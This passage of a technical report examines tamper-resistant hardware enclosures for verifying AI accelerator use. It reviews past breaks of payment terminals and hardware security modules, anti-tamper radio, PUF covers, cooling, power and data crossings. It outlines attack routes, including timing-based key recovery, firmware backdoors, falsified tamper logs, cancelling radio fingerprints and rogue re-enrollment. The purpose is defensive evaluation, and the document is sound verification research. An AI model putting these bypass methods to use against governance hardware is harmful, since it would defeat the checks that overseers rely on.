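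Later researchers also found ways around the sensors. eWeek's *Black Hat Credit Card Payment Terminals at Risk* describes how a researcher took control of a terminal by inserting a malicious card. The terminal then collected the details of later customers' cards. The manufacturer was working on a fix.

*Outdated payment protocols expose customers and merchants* (2015), by the German security firm SRLabs, describes a worse design error. Many German terminals held the same secret key for signing requests to read a PIN. An attacker could work out valid signatures from how long some models' security modules took to respond, then use them against more secure models that held the same key. SRLabs recommended a separate key for every terminal.

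Separating the processors inside a payment terminal can limit the damage when one is compromised. According to daily.dev's *Root shell on credit card terminal*, a researcher gained full control of the Linux system in a Worldline Yomani XR, despite its elaborate tamper sensors, because a maintenance connection was accessible from outside. But that system handled only networking and updates, while a separate secure processor handled the payments. SRLabs' *Payment terminals allow for remote PIN capture and card cloning* describes an incomplete separation, in which the exposed processor could control the display and the PIN pad. An attacker who took over that processor could therefore collect PINs without extracting a key. For the same reason, the ordinary processor in a governed server should have no command that resets or bypasses the counter.

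### HSMs broken through their software

The IBM 4758 had a mesh and the highest certificate available. Clayton and Bond (2003) extracted a key from it that could be used to calculate customers' PINs, without attacking the enclosure. They combined flaws in the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the card's standard financial software. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2001-0856* (2001), an entry in a database of security flaws, the attacker needed physical access to the system and permission to combine parts of keys. The designers presumably assumed that this limited permission would not expose other keys. A dishonest bank manager or a data center operator might have both the access and the permission.

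Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems* reported that a US agency had validated the physical security of such devices but not their software. The 4758's certificate did cover its startup code, but not the CCA software that ran above it. Only cards running the CCA were vulnerable, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. An announcement of the attack, which Levy posted to a security mailing list under the same title, warned that banks would remain vulnerable until IBM fixed the CCA.

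Petrie and Aarne suggest certifying the processor that would monitor an AI accelerator through a process similar to FIPS 140-3. To catch a flaw like the one in the IBM 4758, the certification would have to cover the program that counts computation and every command that program accepts.

A later case involved a plug-in HSM certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, according to Sophos' *Researchers crack digital safe using HSM flaw* (2019). Bédrune and Campana, who worked for the French security company Ledger, evaluated the device and helped improve its security, as they describe in *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (2019). Ledger's summary of the same title (2019) reports that the company's team found 14 vulnerabilities. The abstract of the talk, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules* (2019), states that an attacker could retrieve every secret remotely. The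 researchers also exploited a flaw in the check on new firmware to install a backdoor that survived later updates.

The researchers did not name the manufacturer. Surdhar (2019) wrote in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger. He also wrote that the attack went through PKCS#11, a standard interface that other programs use to send commands to an HSM. Entrust competes with Thales, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the case.

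An intact mesh does not stop this kind of attack. The mesh protects the keys from someone who opens the device, but the software has to use those keys, and whoever controls the software can use them too. The inspector's remote check from the previous section might not reveal the problem, because the mesh has not been triggered, the signing key still exists, and a device with a backdoor might return a valid signature on a false report.

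### A box that opened without a trace

According to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, a recent flaw in Entrust's HSMs could let an attacker with physical access bypass the tamper label, open the chassis without leaving evidence and gain privileged access to the board that manages it. The flaw affects the rack-mounted nShield Connect XC and two related models. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693* refers to an advisory by Google's security researchers, who presumably found the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed.

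According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59696 Detail*, the attacker could also change or erase the record of tamper events through the same board. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59694* (2025) adds that permanent changes to the board's firmware could affect how the device starts up. All these flaws concern the management board, so they do not show that anyone defeated the mesh of the cryptographic module inside the box.

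The flaws would still have been serious for an inspector, who might have taken an undamaged label and an empty log as confirming each other. The designers had relied on the label to show that someone had reached the board, but the board also controlled the log, so a single intrusion could have falsified both. Entrust fixed the flaws in software versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0. New software can close off the board, but it cannot make a label harder to bypass or restore erased records. A verifier who takes over such a box should have its management board examined before trusting the box.

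### Why no public break is weak evidence

No published attack appears to have breached the mesh of the IBM 4758 or its successors, or Private Machines' Level 4 enclosure. But makers and intelligence services keep quiet about breaches, and few outsiders have attempted one.

Drimer and colleagues counted over 200 types of payment terminal offered in Europe and described their study as the first open evaluation of any of them, even though terminals cost only $20. IBM's 4758 card cost about $4,000. If each failed attempt ruined a device, a hundred attempts would cost $2,000 with terminals and $400,000 with the 4758. Bédrune and Campana began their paper by explaining what an HSM does, because few readers would have used one.

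Researchers who want a key have little reason to attack the mesh when the software is easier. Clayton and Bond attacked the 4758's software, so their success is not evidence of how long its mesh would have lasted. The lack of published breaks suggests that a few academics with a small budget cannot get through the mesh, but it is not evidence that a state laboratory with spare cards and several years would fail.

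### The inertial HSM

Most attempts to improve the mesh make its lines finer. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) instead proposes spinning a coarse mesh. Bridging or bypassing the lines takes delicate work with probes, glue or solder, which is very hard to do while the mesh rotates about 17 times a second.

In their inertial HSM, the protected computer stays still and the mesh rotates around it. An attacker would first want to stop the rotation, so an accelerometer on the moving part measures the outward acceleration

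$$a = \omega^2 r$$

where $\omega$ is the angular speed and $r$ the sensor's distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and 10 cm, this is about 110 times the acceleration of gravity. Braking to 500 rpm reduces it to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor would notice. The moving part also sends frequent encrypted messages to the computer inside, so that silence can count as an alarm.

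An attacker could try to rotate a tool in step with the mesh. To keep the tool within 5 mm of one spot on the mesh for ten seconds, its speed would have to match the mesh's to within about 0.05 rpm. A remote-controlled arm on the rotating tool would then have to disable the mesh and cut a large enough opening. Götte and Scheuermann consider this infeasible.

They built a prototype from printed circuit boards and a hobby drone motor. It ran at over 1,000 rpm, although it vibrated and they had to clamp it to the workbench. Light carried power and data to the moving part. Above 300 rpm, the measured acceleration was within 0.5% of the theoretical value. Because acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, this corresponds to a speed error of about 0.25%, or 2.5 rpm at 1,000 rpm. But they had calibrated the sensor on the same measurements, so a new device in daily use might be less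 accurate.

The paper claims security comparable to that of commercial HSMs, but it reports no attempt to break the prototype. The weakest point is the shaft, because it passes through the mesh where the mesh moves slowest. A second rotating disc inside could narrow the gap, but the prototype doesn't have one. The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are computers the size of a bank card, but not for a server board. The design also does not protect against software attacks.

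The need for constant power may be the biggest obstacle for AI hardware. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the motor would use 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would run it for ten hours. A spare unit stored for six months without mains power would need about 440 such batteries, whereas the sensor circuit in the previous section could run for years on one small cell. However, the gaps in a rotating mesh let cooling air through, and a technician can open the device for repairs because it contains no resin.

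### A reviewer's checklist

A person reviewing a key-erasing enclosure for AI hardware should get answers to these questions before accepting it:

1. Which signals cross the boundary? List every secret and every measurement the verifier relies on, and trace each one to the signed report. Every wire and every software command that crosses the boundary needs a stated protection. If encryption protects it, check whether anyone can switch the encryption off.
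2. Where does the sensor coverage end? Ask for a drawing that shows the joints, cable entries, maintenance connections and any circuit boards outside the mesh. The tamper log should not be on a board that someone can reach without triggering a sensor.
3. What happens without power? Götte and Scheuermann, in their slides for *Can't touch this*, describe an HSM as a device that always has power and destroys its contents when the power fails. The Entrust module with a flat battery, described earlier, keeps its secrets until mains power returns. The reviewer should have both the battery and the mains supply disconnected in a test, in either order, and see whether the keys survive and whether the sensors still work.
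4. Who chose and paid the evaluators? Get the full report and check the official list for the exact hardware and software versions. If the manufacturer or the operator paid, commission a second test from people who earn more when they find a flaw.

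## Recognising an enclosure by its radio or electrical fingerprint

The key-erasing modules described so far are small, and most depend on a battery. Two lines of research each try to avoid one of these limits by fingerprinting the whole enclosure. A circuit inside measures how radio waves bounce around the case, or how the electrical properties of the cover vary from place to place. It then compares the result with a measurement taken when the enclosure was intact. The radio method could protect a complete server with a few antennas, and the electrical method could protect a device stored for years without power.

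### Radio waves inside a metal case

In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues put two antennas inside a closed metal case. One sends out radio waves, which bounce off walls, circuit boards and cables on their way to the other. The reflections strengthen the received signal at some frequencies and weaken it at others, in a pattern that depends on everything in the case. A needle pushed through the lid adds reflections and changes the pattern.

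The system first has to be enrolled, which means recording a reference pattern in a trusted place. In these experiments the reference covered 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. Once the server is in service, the system keeps repeating the measurement. If $a$ is the current signal strength at one frequency and $b$ is the reference strength, their distance score simplifies to

$$d = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

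The score is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A drop from 10 to 5 gives 0.2, and so does a drop from 0.1 to 0.05, so faint frequencies count as much as strong ones. The system averages the scores over all frequencies and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. A needle that halved the signal at ten of the 500 frequencies and left the rest unchanged would produce an average of 0.004.

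The threshold has to be higher than the scores that harmless changes produce. In the server that Staat and colleagues tested, the pattern jumped when the fans started, and it rose and fell with the load on the processors. To compensate, they extended enrollment to 300 measurements taken while varying the load, then discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This calibration requires no simulated attacks, so a manufacturer could do it for every unit.

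### Needles in a running server

A robot simulated the attacks by lowering metal needles through pre-drilled holes. In an empty aluminum box, the system detected needles only 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. The first 10 mm of a needle had little effect on the measurement because the radio field is weak close to a metal wall.

The more realistic test used a fan-cooled Dell server measuring 45 by 76 by 9 cm. For ten days the robot inserted a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm, while the server's load cycled between idle and full about every three hours. The processors' temperature varied by more than 20°C. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the time of the test. It detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions when it used radio chips that cost under $5 instead of a laboratory instrument.

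Those 117 positions were among 170 places in the server where a needle would fit. The researchers left out most of the others because the antennas barely covered that part of the server, so the confirmed detections amount to about two-thirds of the places a needle could reach. More antennas could raise that share, but the designer would have to map the coverage of each server model. The underside of the main circuit board, close to the metal floor, would probably remain poorly protected without a redesign.

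Staat and colleagues had no false alarms at these detection rates, but only because they chose a threshold that excluded them after seeing the data. Suppose they set it at the highest score the untouched server produced in the ten days. If later days were like those ten, the server would have a 50% chance of exceeding that score in the next ten days and about a 95% chance in the next six months. An operator with 10,000 such servers could expect about 9,500 of them to raise a false alarm within six months. A higher threshold would prevent most of these alarms but miss more needles, and a ten-day run is too short to show how many more.

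The method is also slow. Each measurement took a quarter of a second, and the system averaged ten, so a complete reading took about 2.5 seconds. Even fast erasure is of little use if the alarm comes seconds late. Staat and colleagues had not optimized for speed and expect that engineers could shorten the delay.

A radio system still needs a battery because it has to run continuously. It must treat any loss of power as possible tampering, since someone could have altered it while it was off. The researchers also warn that shipping would expose a server to vibration, humidity and temperatures that they did not test. They tested only metal needles, and a mostly plastic object might leave a much fainter trace.

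### An attacker who builds a copy

The original design relies on the interior of a server being too complicated for anyone to calculate how an intrusion will change the pattern. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, think a determined attacker might copy or simulate the server to learn what change to expect, then transmit a signal that cancels it. This risk is more serious for AI hardware than for most equipment, because a data center operator already owns thousands of nearly identical servers.

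To make the interior change in a way the attacker can't predict, they added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two ways of reflecting a wave. This reconfigurable surface has $2^{64}$ possible settings, about 18 billion billion, and each can produce a different pattern. At enrollment the system records a reference for every setting it will use. Later it chooses among these settings and keeps the current one secret.

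The researchers tested this in a desktop computer, with a 0.3 mm needle inserted 20 mm deep at 250 positions. An attacker who knew the setting could largely hide the needle, but one who had to use the average over many settings could only weaken its trace. Against the second attacker, the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles at the frequencies where the surface had the most effect. The researchers calculated the effect of the cancelling signal from their measurements rather than transmitting one, but they favoured the attacker by assuming that the signal would reach the receiver undistorted.

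The protection now depends on keeping the setting secret, so the circuit that chooses it has to be inside the tamper boundary and out of reach of the operator's software. Otherwise the operator could read the setting and cancel the change exactly.

The surface also helps with radio regulations and fans. The original system used 7 GHz of bandwidth, much of which overlaps with frequencies that regulators assign to other users. In the desktop computer, a system with the full bandwidth missed no needles. Restricting it to a particular 20 MHz band, with the surface at a fixed setting, raised the share of missed needles to 77%. In a narrow band, a single running fan also made the system nearly useless unless the team chose a setting that suppressed the fan's effect:

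| Condition | Random settings: false alarms | Random settings: missed needles | Chosen setting: false alarms | Chosen setting: missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% | 0% | 25% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, new threshold | 0% | 77% | 0% | 23% |

With the fan running and a new threshold, the chosen setting cut missed needles from 77% to 23%, which is still nearly one in four. The false-alarm rates of zero have the same weakness as in the earlier study, since Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set each threshold at the highest score they had observed without a needle. The 2.4% false-alarm rate is more informative because it comes from a threshold set before the fan was on. But it is far too high for practical use. A system taking one measurement per second would raise a false alarm about every 42 seconds.

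### A cover that contains the key

The electrical method uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key or fingerprint from random manufacturing variation that nobody can reproduce on purpose. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues used the protective cover itself as the PUF. Damaging the cover changes the key, so the device doesn't need to react while it is switched off, whereas a battery-backed mesh has to detect the damage and then erase a stored key.

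Each cover is a flexible circuit board, 14 by 14 cm, with two layers of 16 copper electrodes that cross at 256 points. Each crossing stores a small electric charge, and the amount varies slightly because no two copper lines are exactly alike. A circuit under the cover compares neighboring crossings in pairs, which gives 128 readings. The team made 115 covers with ordinary commercial technology, so a buyer would not depend on a single specialist supplier.

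At the factory, the device measures its cover, derives a key from the measurement and uses it to encrypt its secrets. In a governed server, these would include the signing key. The device doesn't store the derived key. Every time it starts, it measures the cover and derives the key again to decrypt the secrets. If someone has drilled through the cover, the device derives the wrong key and the signing key stays encrypted.

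### Correcting the readings without correcting the attack

No two measurements of the same cover are identical, but a key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the device rounds its readings. Immler and colleagues divided the range of readings, −10,000 to 10,000 points, into 40 intervals of 500 points each. If a reading at the factory is 1,130, it falls in the interval from 1,000 to 1,500. The device stores the distance to the middle of that interval, 120 points, and adds it to every later reading. A later reading of 1,300 becomes 1,420, which is still in the right interval, but a reading of 1,400 becomes 1,520, which is in the next one. Each reading can therefore drift by up to 250 points in either direction without causing an error.

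An error-correcting code repairs the remaining mistakes. A simplified example needs only five bits from the cover, say 10110. The factory picks a secret bit at random, say 1, and writes it five times as 11111. It compares the two strings and stores a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 01001. Later the device measures the cover, flips the bits in the places marked by a 1, and takes the majority:

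| When | Bits from the cover | After flipping | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the factory | 10110 | 11111 | 1 |
| On a warm day, one bit wrong | 10010 | 11011 | 1 |
| After drilling, three bits wrong | 01010 | 00011 | 0 |

The device still recovered the secret when heat changed one bit, but drilling changed three, so the majority came out wrong. Someone who copies the stored string can't work out the secret from it, because they learn only that the cover's bits were either 10110, which would make the secret bit 1, or 01001, which would make it 0.

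The main difficulty is that stronger error correction makes the device more reliable in hot weather but less sensitive to an intruder. In the example, a majority vote over five bits corrects any two errors, whatever caused them. If the drill had changed only two bits, the device would have recovered the right secret and started as usual. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, designed a code that corrects as many errors as noise and heat are likely to cause, but leaves an attacker whose readings also contain drilling damage too uncertain about the secret. In their simulation, a 306-bit secret from the cover gave about 100 bits of security against such an attacker.

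### Holes, repairs and heat

Immler and colleagues designed the cover to detect holes at least 0.3 mm wide, about the same limit as the envelope on one of IBM's cards. Such a hole cuts at least one electrode in each layer and should change at least 23 of the 128 readings. In one test, a hole changed 47. Even 23 wrong readings destroy about 80 bits of the key. An attacker who could try a billion keys per second would need tens of millions of years to guess those bits.

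The cover gave less protection when the testers repaired the cut electrodes. After one repaired 0.3 mm hole, only eight readings were wrong, equivalent to about 28 missing bits, which the same attacker could guess in less than a second. The repair disproved the assumption that damage to the cover is permanent. But the testers had used their knowledge of that cover's readings to choose the spot, and an attacker would still need to obtain the other 120 readings from inside the enclosure. A second measurement, which records the full charge at each crossing rather than the difference between neighbors, also showed a clear change. The team recommends combining both measurements and suggests materials that would make repairs harder.

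A buyer should also be cautious about the total number of random bits a vendor claims for a cover, because an attacker may learn some of them. Immler and colleagues estimated about 665 bits under ideal conditions, which seems enough for a 128-bit key. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated how much stays secret from an attacker who knows part of the cover's readings and the stored correction data. In one practical scenario, a design needs at least 459 three-bit readings for 128-bit security. The covers provide only 128 readings but divide each more finely, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Maringer and Hiller also prove that one existing implementation must either leak information through its correction data or be insecure in some other way. In a specification, a buyer should therefore ask for the security that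 remains after a defined amount of damage.

Temperature is the main threat to reliability. Garb and colleagues analyzed measurements of the covers taken between −20°C and 60°C. Even after a correction for the average drift, warming a cover from 20°C to 60°C shifted most readings by up to 700 points, and the largest shift was 1,500. Each reading tolerates a shift of only 250 points, so the code has many errors to correct. Heat could still be distinguished from drilling overall, because heat widened the spread of readings by about 207 points, compared with 787 for a drilled hole. An enclosure around AI chips could get hotter than 60°C, which would reduce this margin.

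Designers usually aim for key failures in no more than one in a million starts, or even one in a billion, according to Maringer and Hiller. If 10,000 devices each restart once a week, a one-in-a-million rate means about one failure every two years. That would be tolerable even if each failure destroyed a device, and the device could also retry a few times. But these are design targets, and a buyer would need test results for the temperatures in its own data center.

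### While the server runs, and after a repair

A PUF cover protects an unpowered device without a battery. When the device starts, the circuit repeats its measurements to reduce noise. This is the slow step, but it took only 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. The key and the decrypted secrets are then in memory, so the cover has to be checked continuously, like an ordinary mesh. Cutting the power stops these checks, so the designer also has to make sure that the memory clears quickly when this happens.

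Repairs require a new enrollment with either method. A technician can open a server protected by radio, replace a part, close the lid and record a new reference. Removing a PUF cover is likely to destroy it, so the device then needs a new cover and a new key. Garb and colleagues note that their scheme also allows a second enrollment after transport.

Enrollment, when the device records its reference fingerprint, is the riskiest step for an inspector. An operator who could start enrollment alone could open the server, alter the counter, close the lid and record the altered state as the new reference. Later measurements would then match that reference and reveal no change. The device should therefore accept a new enrollment only with the verifier's signature, and the verifier should have someone examine the hardware before signing. The examination must include the accelerators, because an enclosure's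 fingerprint cannot show whether the right chips were inside when it was recorded.

Size is also an obstacle for the covers. The Dell server's lid alone has about 17 times the area of one cover, and a larger cover is more likely to have a manufacturing defect. Staat and colleagues consider PUF covers promising for circuit boards but hard to extend to a whole system. Covers might therefore suit a small module that holds the signing key and the counter, while radio is used to monitor the server around it.

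None of the experiments described here used AI accelerators or liquid cooling. The radio tests used a desktop computer and an older server with ordinary processors, both cooled by fans. Moving coolant, flexing hoses and changes in fan speed might alter the radio pattern. Before relying on either method, a verifier should ask for a trial of several months on the intended server, with its normal cooling and workloads. The testers should fix the threshold before the trial begins, so that the trial can produce a real false-alarm rate.

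## Getting heat, power and data through a sealed enclosure

Meshes and PUF covers suit small modules that produce little heat. An HSM on a plug-in card typically uses tens of watts, so its designer can encase it in resin and let the heat escape through the resin. A B200, the AI chip in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. It also needs heavy copper conductors for power and links that carry terabytes of data per second. Coolant, power and data all have to cross the tamper boundary, and each crossing is a place where an intruder could enter or secrets could leak.

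### How much heat has to leave

Newer chips produce more heat. In a June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA assumed 1,800 watts for each chip in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a final rating of 2,300 watts.

Published power figures for whole racks differ. NVIDIA bases power planning for its 72-chip Vera Rubin rack on 227 kW at the highest setting, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling sized for the same figure. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW. But NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* gives 330 kW for the same rack, without explanation. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a 110 kW unit. Three of these would deliver 330 kW, so the higher figure may be the capacity of the power supplies rather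 than the expected heat. An enclosure designer would need to confirm with the manufacturer which figure applies.

Other racks use similar amounts of power or more. ABI Research describes a reference design by AMD and Schneider Electric for 246 kW racks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) reports plans for racks of up to 600 kW in 2027.

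The amount of coolant follows from

$$P = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $P$ is the heat in watts, $\dot{m}$ the mass of coolant flowing per second, $c$ the energy that warms one kilogram of it by one degree, and $\Delta T$ its temperature rise. For water, $c$ is about 4,190 joules. Removing 1,200 watts with a rise of 10°C takes 0.029 kg of water per second, or about 1.7 liters a minute.

| Heat source | Water per minute, 10°C rise | Air per second, 20°C rise |
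|---|---|---|
| HSM card, assumed 25 W | 0.04 liters | 1 liter |
| B200 chip, 1.2 kW | 1.7 liters | 50 liters |
| Rubin chip, reported 2.3 kW | 3.3 liters | 95 liters |
| Vera Rubin rack, 227 kW | 325 liters | 9,400 liters |
| Planned rack, 600 kW | 860 liters | 25,000 liters |

NVIDIA's design figures fit this calculation. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes coolant that enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. The company specifies a flow of at least 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, or 340 liters a minute for a 227 kW rack. That is slightly more than the flow in the table because a quarter of the coolant is propylene glycol, which carries less heat than water.

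Air cooling is no longer realistic at this density, and the Vera Rubin trays have no fans. Air would have to move at about 7 meters per second to push 9,400 liters per second through the front of a rack 60 cm wide and 2.2 m high.

### Four cooling layouts

Petrie and Aarne suggest four ways to cool a sealed accelerator but report no tests of them, so the thermal penalties below are calculated from typical material properties.

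| Layout | What has to be monitored | What a leak does |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between chip and cooler | The thin layer over the chip, its edges, and the underside of the package | Wets parts outside the boundary |
| Cooler inside, pipes through the wall | Pipe entries, coolant flow, moisture inside | Wets the electronics and may look like an intrusion |
| Closed inner loop, heat exchanger at the wall | Exchanger plates, pressure in the inner loop | Mixes the two coolants, or wets the electronics if an inner joint fails |
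| Air through metal foam | The foam, its edges, airflow | Spills no liquid, but a gap around the foam is a possible way in |

**Boundary between chip and cooler.** The temperature difference that drives heat through a layer of thickness $t$, area $A$ and conductivity $k$ is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,t}{k\,A}$$

Suppose a polymer mesh 0.1 mm thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree, lies between a 16 cm² chip and its cooler. To shed 1,200 watts through the mesh, the chip would have to be 375°C hotter than the cooler, so an ordinary mesh cannot go between them. The same mesh would make a 25-watt HSM run about 8°C hotter.

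If the designer can allow a 5°C rise, a layer of the same thickness needs a conductivity of at least 15, which is 75 times the polymer's. Alumina, a common ceramic, has a conductivity of about 25 and would add 3°C. But the extra layer needs a second joint filled with thermal paste. If that paste is 0.05 mm thick and has a conductivity of 5, it adds another 7.5°C. The alumina and paste together add about 10°C at 1,200 watts and 20°C at 2,300 watts.

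Temperature also makes the layer harder to monitor. If a chip warms a copper mesh by 30°C between idle and full load, the mesh's resistance rises by about 12%. Comparing two halves of the mesh, as in the earlier example, may not be enough, because chips have hot spots and a 5°C difference between the halves would reach a 2% alarm threshold. The designer would need to divide the mesh into many small sections, each with its own temperature sensor.

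This layout leaves the whole cooler outside the enclosure, so a technician can replace it without opening the enclosure. The sealed boundary still has to continue around and under the chip package, where the power and data connections are.

**Putting the cooler inside the enclosure and running pipes through the wall** adds no temperature rise but needs large holes. The example mesh was designed to catch any hole wider than 0.6 mm. If coolant flows at 2 meters per second, a B200 needs a pipe with an inner diameter of just over 4 mm. Dividing a Vera Rubin rack's heat among its 18 compute trays gives 12.6 kW per tray, which needs a 14 mm pipe. A single pipe for the whole rack would have to be 6 cm wide.

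A designer can close some of this gap by bending the pipe, surrounding the entry with mesh and fitting a screen that liquid can pass but a tool cannot. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using radio to sense the shape of such a barrier. If the screen adds 10 kilopascals of resistance, a tenth of atmospheric pressure, a pump with 50% efficiency needs only about 110 extra watts for the whole rack. Clogging is the greater worry, so the operator would need a good filter upstream, outside the boundary.

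The operator also controls the coolant. If the flow stops while a chip is drawing 1,200 watts, a half-kilogram copper cold plate heats up by about 6°C per second. It would go from 50°C to 90°C, the temperature at which IBM's 4769 erases its secrets, in six or seven seconds. The server should therefore cut power to the chips as soon as the flow drops, and the sensor that can trigger erasure should be well away from the chips.

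A mesh that measures capacitance reacts to moisture, so one leaking joint could destroy the keys. A moisture sensor at the lowest point of the enclosure would help the controller tell a leak from an intrusion, stop the chips and close valves outside the boundary.

Current hardware makes this layout easier than it used to be. NVIDIA's cooling design routes coolant to several chips through a single inlet and outlet, and its new trays contain no hoses. The company also describes the trays' front panels as "sealed", but this means that they have no ventilation holes, not that they protect against tampering.

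In a **closed inner loop**, the coolant that touches the cold plates never leaves the enclosure. It transfers its heat through metal plates to a second coolant outside. Data centers already use this principle. In NVIDIA's design, a distribution unit passes heat from the rack's loop to a separate building loop, but that unit is in a service area outside the data hall. A sealed server would need another heat exchanger in its own wall.

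If the exchanger transfers 4,000 watts per square meter for each degree of temperature difference, and the designer allows a 5°C difference, a B200 needs 0.06 m² of plate and a Vera Rubin rack needs about 11 m², folded into a compact stack. To keep the chips at the same temperature, the operator has to supply coolant at 40°C instead of 45°C. NVIDIA cites industry estimates that each degree changes the cost of chilling by about 4%, so the colder coolant would raise that cost by roughly a fifth wherever chillers are running. The increase could be much smaller in a cool climate, where outdoor air does most of the cooling.

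If a heat exchanger separates the inner coolant loop from the outer one, no pipe leads from outside to the electronics. The exchanger is the weak point, because its plates are thin and the outer coolant flows against them. Keeping the two loops at different pressures would help detect a hole in a plate, since the hole would change the inner pressure. Heating also changes that pressure, so the monitoring circuit has to correct for temperature. The inner loop also needs its own pump inside the sealed enclosure, where it is hard to replace.

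**Air through metal foam.** Older fan-cooled accelerators could draw air through foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. At 2 meters per second, one B200 needs 250 cm² of foam for the intake and the same for the exhaust. Eight need 0.2 m² for each, which is more than the front of a server 45 cm wide and 36 cm high. Every 100 pascals of resistance in the foam would add about 17 watts of fan power per chip, assuming a fan efficiency of 30%. Dust would gradually raise the resistance and might also change the radio pattern used to check whether the foam is intact.

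For a new liquid-cooled rack, pipes through the wall seem most practical because they need the fewest changes to existing trays. A closed inner loop is more attractive for a small enclosure that needs high secrecy. Foam will have little use in trays without fans, although the power units may still need it. Flex's shelf uses fans, so it must stay outside the boundary or have openings for air.

### Power feeds

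Electrical power is easier to bring in than coolant because a copper bar is solid, so the manufacturer can mold it into the wall and run the mesh up to its insulation. A tray using 12.6 kW needs about 250 amperes at 50 volts but only 16 amperes at 800 volts, so a higher voltage allows a much thinner bar. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's rack design uses 800 volts of direct current, whereas Flex's shelf for the same rack takes alternating current at 346 to 480 volts, so a specification should name the exact version. NVIDIA also cools the rack's main power bar with liquid, which adds another coolant path if the boundary crosses that bar.

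A sealed power feed can still leak information, because the current a chip draws changes with its work and may reveal something about the computation or even a secret key. Voltage disturbances like those that IBM's cards monitor can also enter through the feed. A filter inside the boundary reduces both risks.

AI companies may want such filters for their own protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how these companies could defend themselves against the most capable states. The draft requires dedicated power conditioning for protected rooms so that nobody outside can analyze the power line. The rooms must also have radio shielding, and their openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression must leave no gap in the perimeter.

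Slow changes in power draw are much harder to filter out than fast ones. To hide a 100 kW swing for one second, a rack must store 100 kilojoules. Hiding it for a minute takes 6 megajoules, or about 1.7 kilowatt-hours. The Vera Rubin rack contains capacitors that smooth its demand, and according to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA reports a 13% lower peak during training. But NVIDIA designed them to reduce strain on the electricity grid, and a partly smoothed load can still reveal when a training run starts and stops.

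A verifier may want the information about power draw that the filter removes. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to falsify without altering the hardware, and suggest using them to cross-check other measurements. The verifier's power sensor should therefore be inside the filter, where it can measure the unfiltered signal, and should sign its readings before they leave the enclosure.

NVIDIA's reference design provides no battery-backed supply for its main AI racks, so an enclosure would depend on its own battery during every power cut.

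### Cables and ports

A Vera Rubin compute tray has many data openings. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists eight network ports of 800 gigabits per second, two of 400, and four connectors for NVLink, which links the chips within a rack. It also lists two USB ports and two network ports for management or ordinary data.

Optical fiber is the safest way to bring a link through the wall. It carries no electricity, so voltage disturbances and electrical noise can't travel along it. A coated fiber is about 0.25 mm wide, so it can pass through a mesh with very little disruption. Copper links have neither advantage. NVLink connections within the rack are copper, and a boundary around a single tray would have to let all of them through.

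Technicians control the machine through its management ports, so these may be more dangerous than the fast ports even though they are slow. The researcher who took over the Worldline payment terminal got in through a similar connection. A governed tray should have a management port only if someone needs it, and that port should accept only signed commands.

### Why links need encryption and authentication

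The enclosure stops protecting data once it leaves through a cable. Encryption prevents someone who taps the cable from reading the data, which may include model weights. Authentication lets the receiver detect any message that someone has altered or forged. Without authentication, an operator could feed a sealed accelerator false data about the rest of a training run, and its counter would record a false total even if it was working correctly.

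Petrie and Aarne propose that the monitoring processors in the accelerators set up the encryption themselves:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each monitoring processor works out which accelerators it has to send data to.
3. It looks up their public keys in a local table, or asks an outside authority to approve the connection and supply the keys.
4. It creates a random session key and sends it in encrypted form to each approved receiver.
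5. The receivers decrypt that key and use it to read and check the incoming data.

An undeclared accelerator never receives a session key, so the operator cannot add it to a sealed cluster just by plugging it in. Session keys could also enforce a limit on how many chips take part in one training run.

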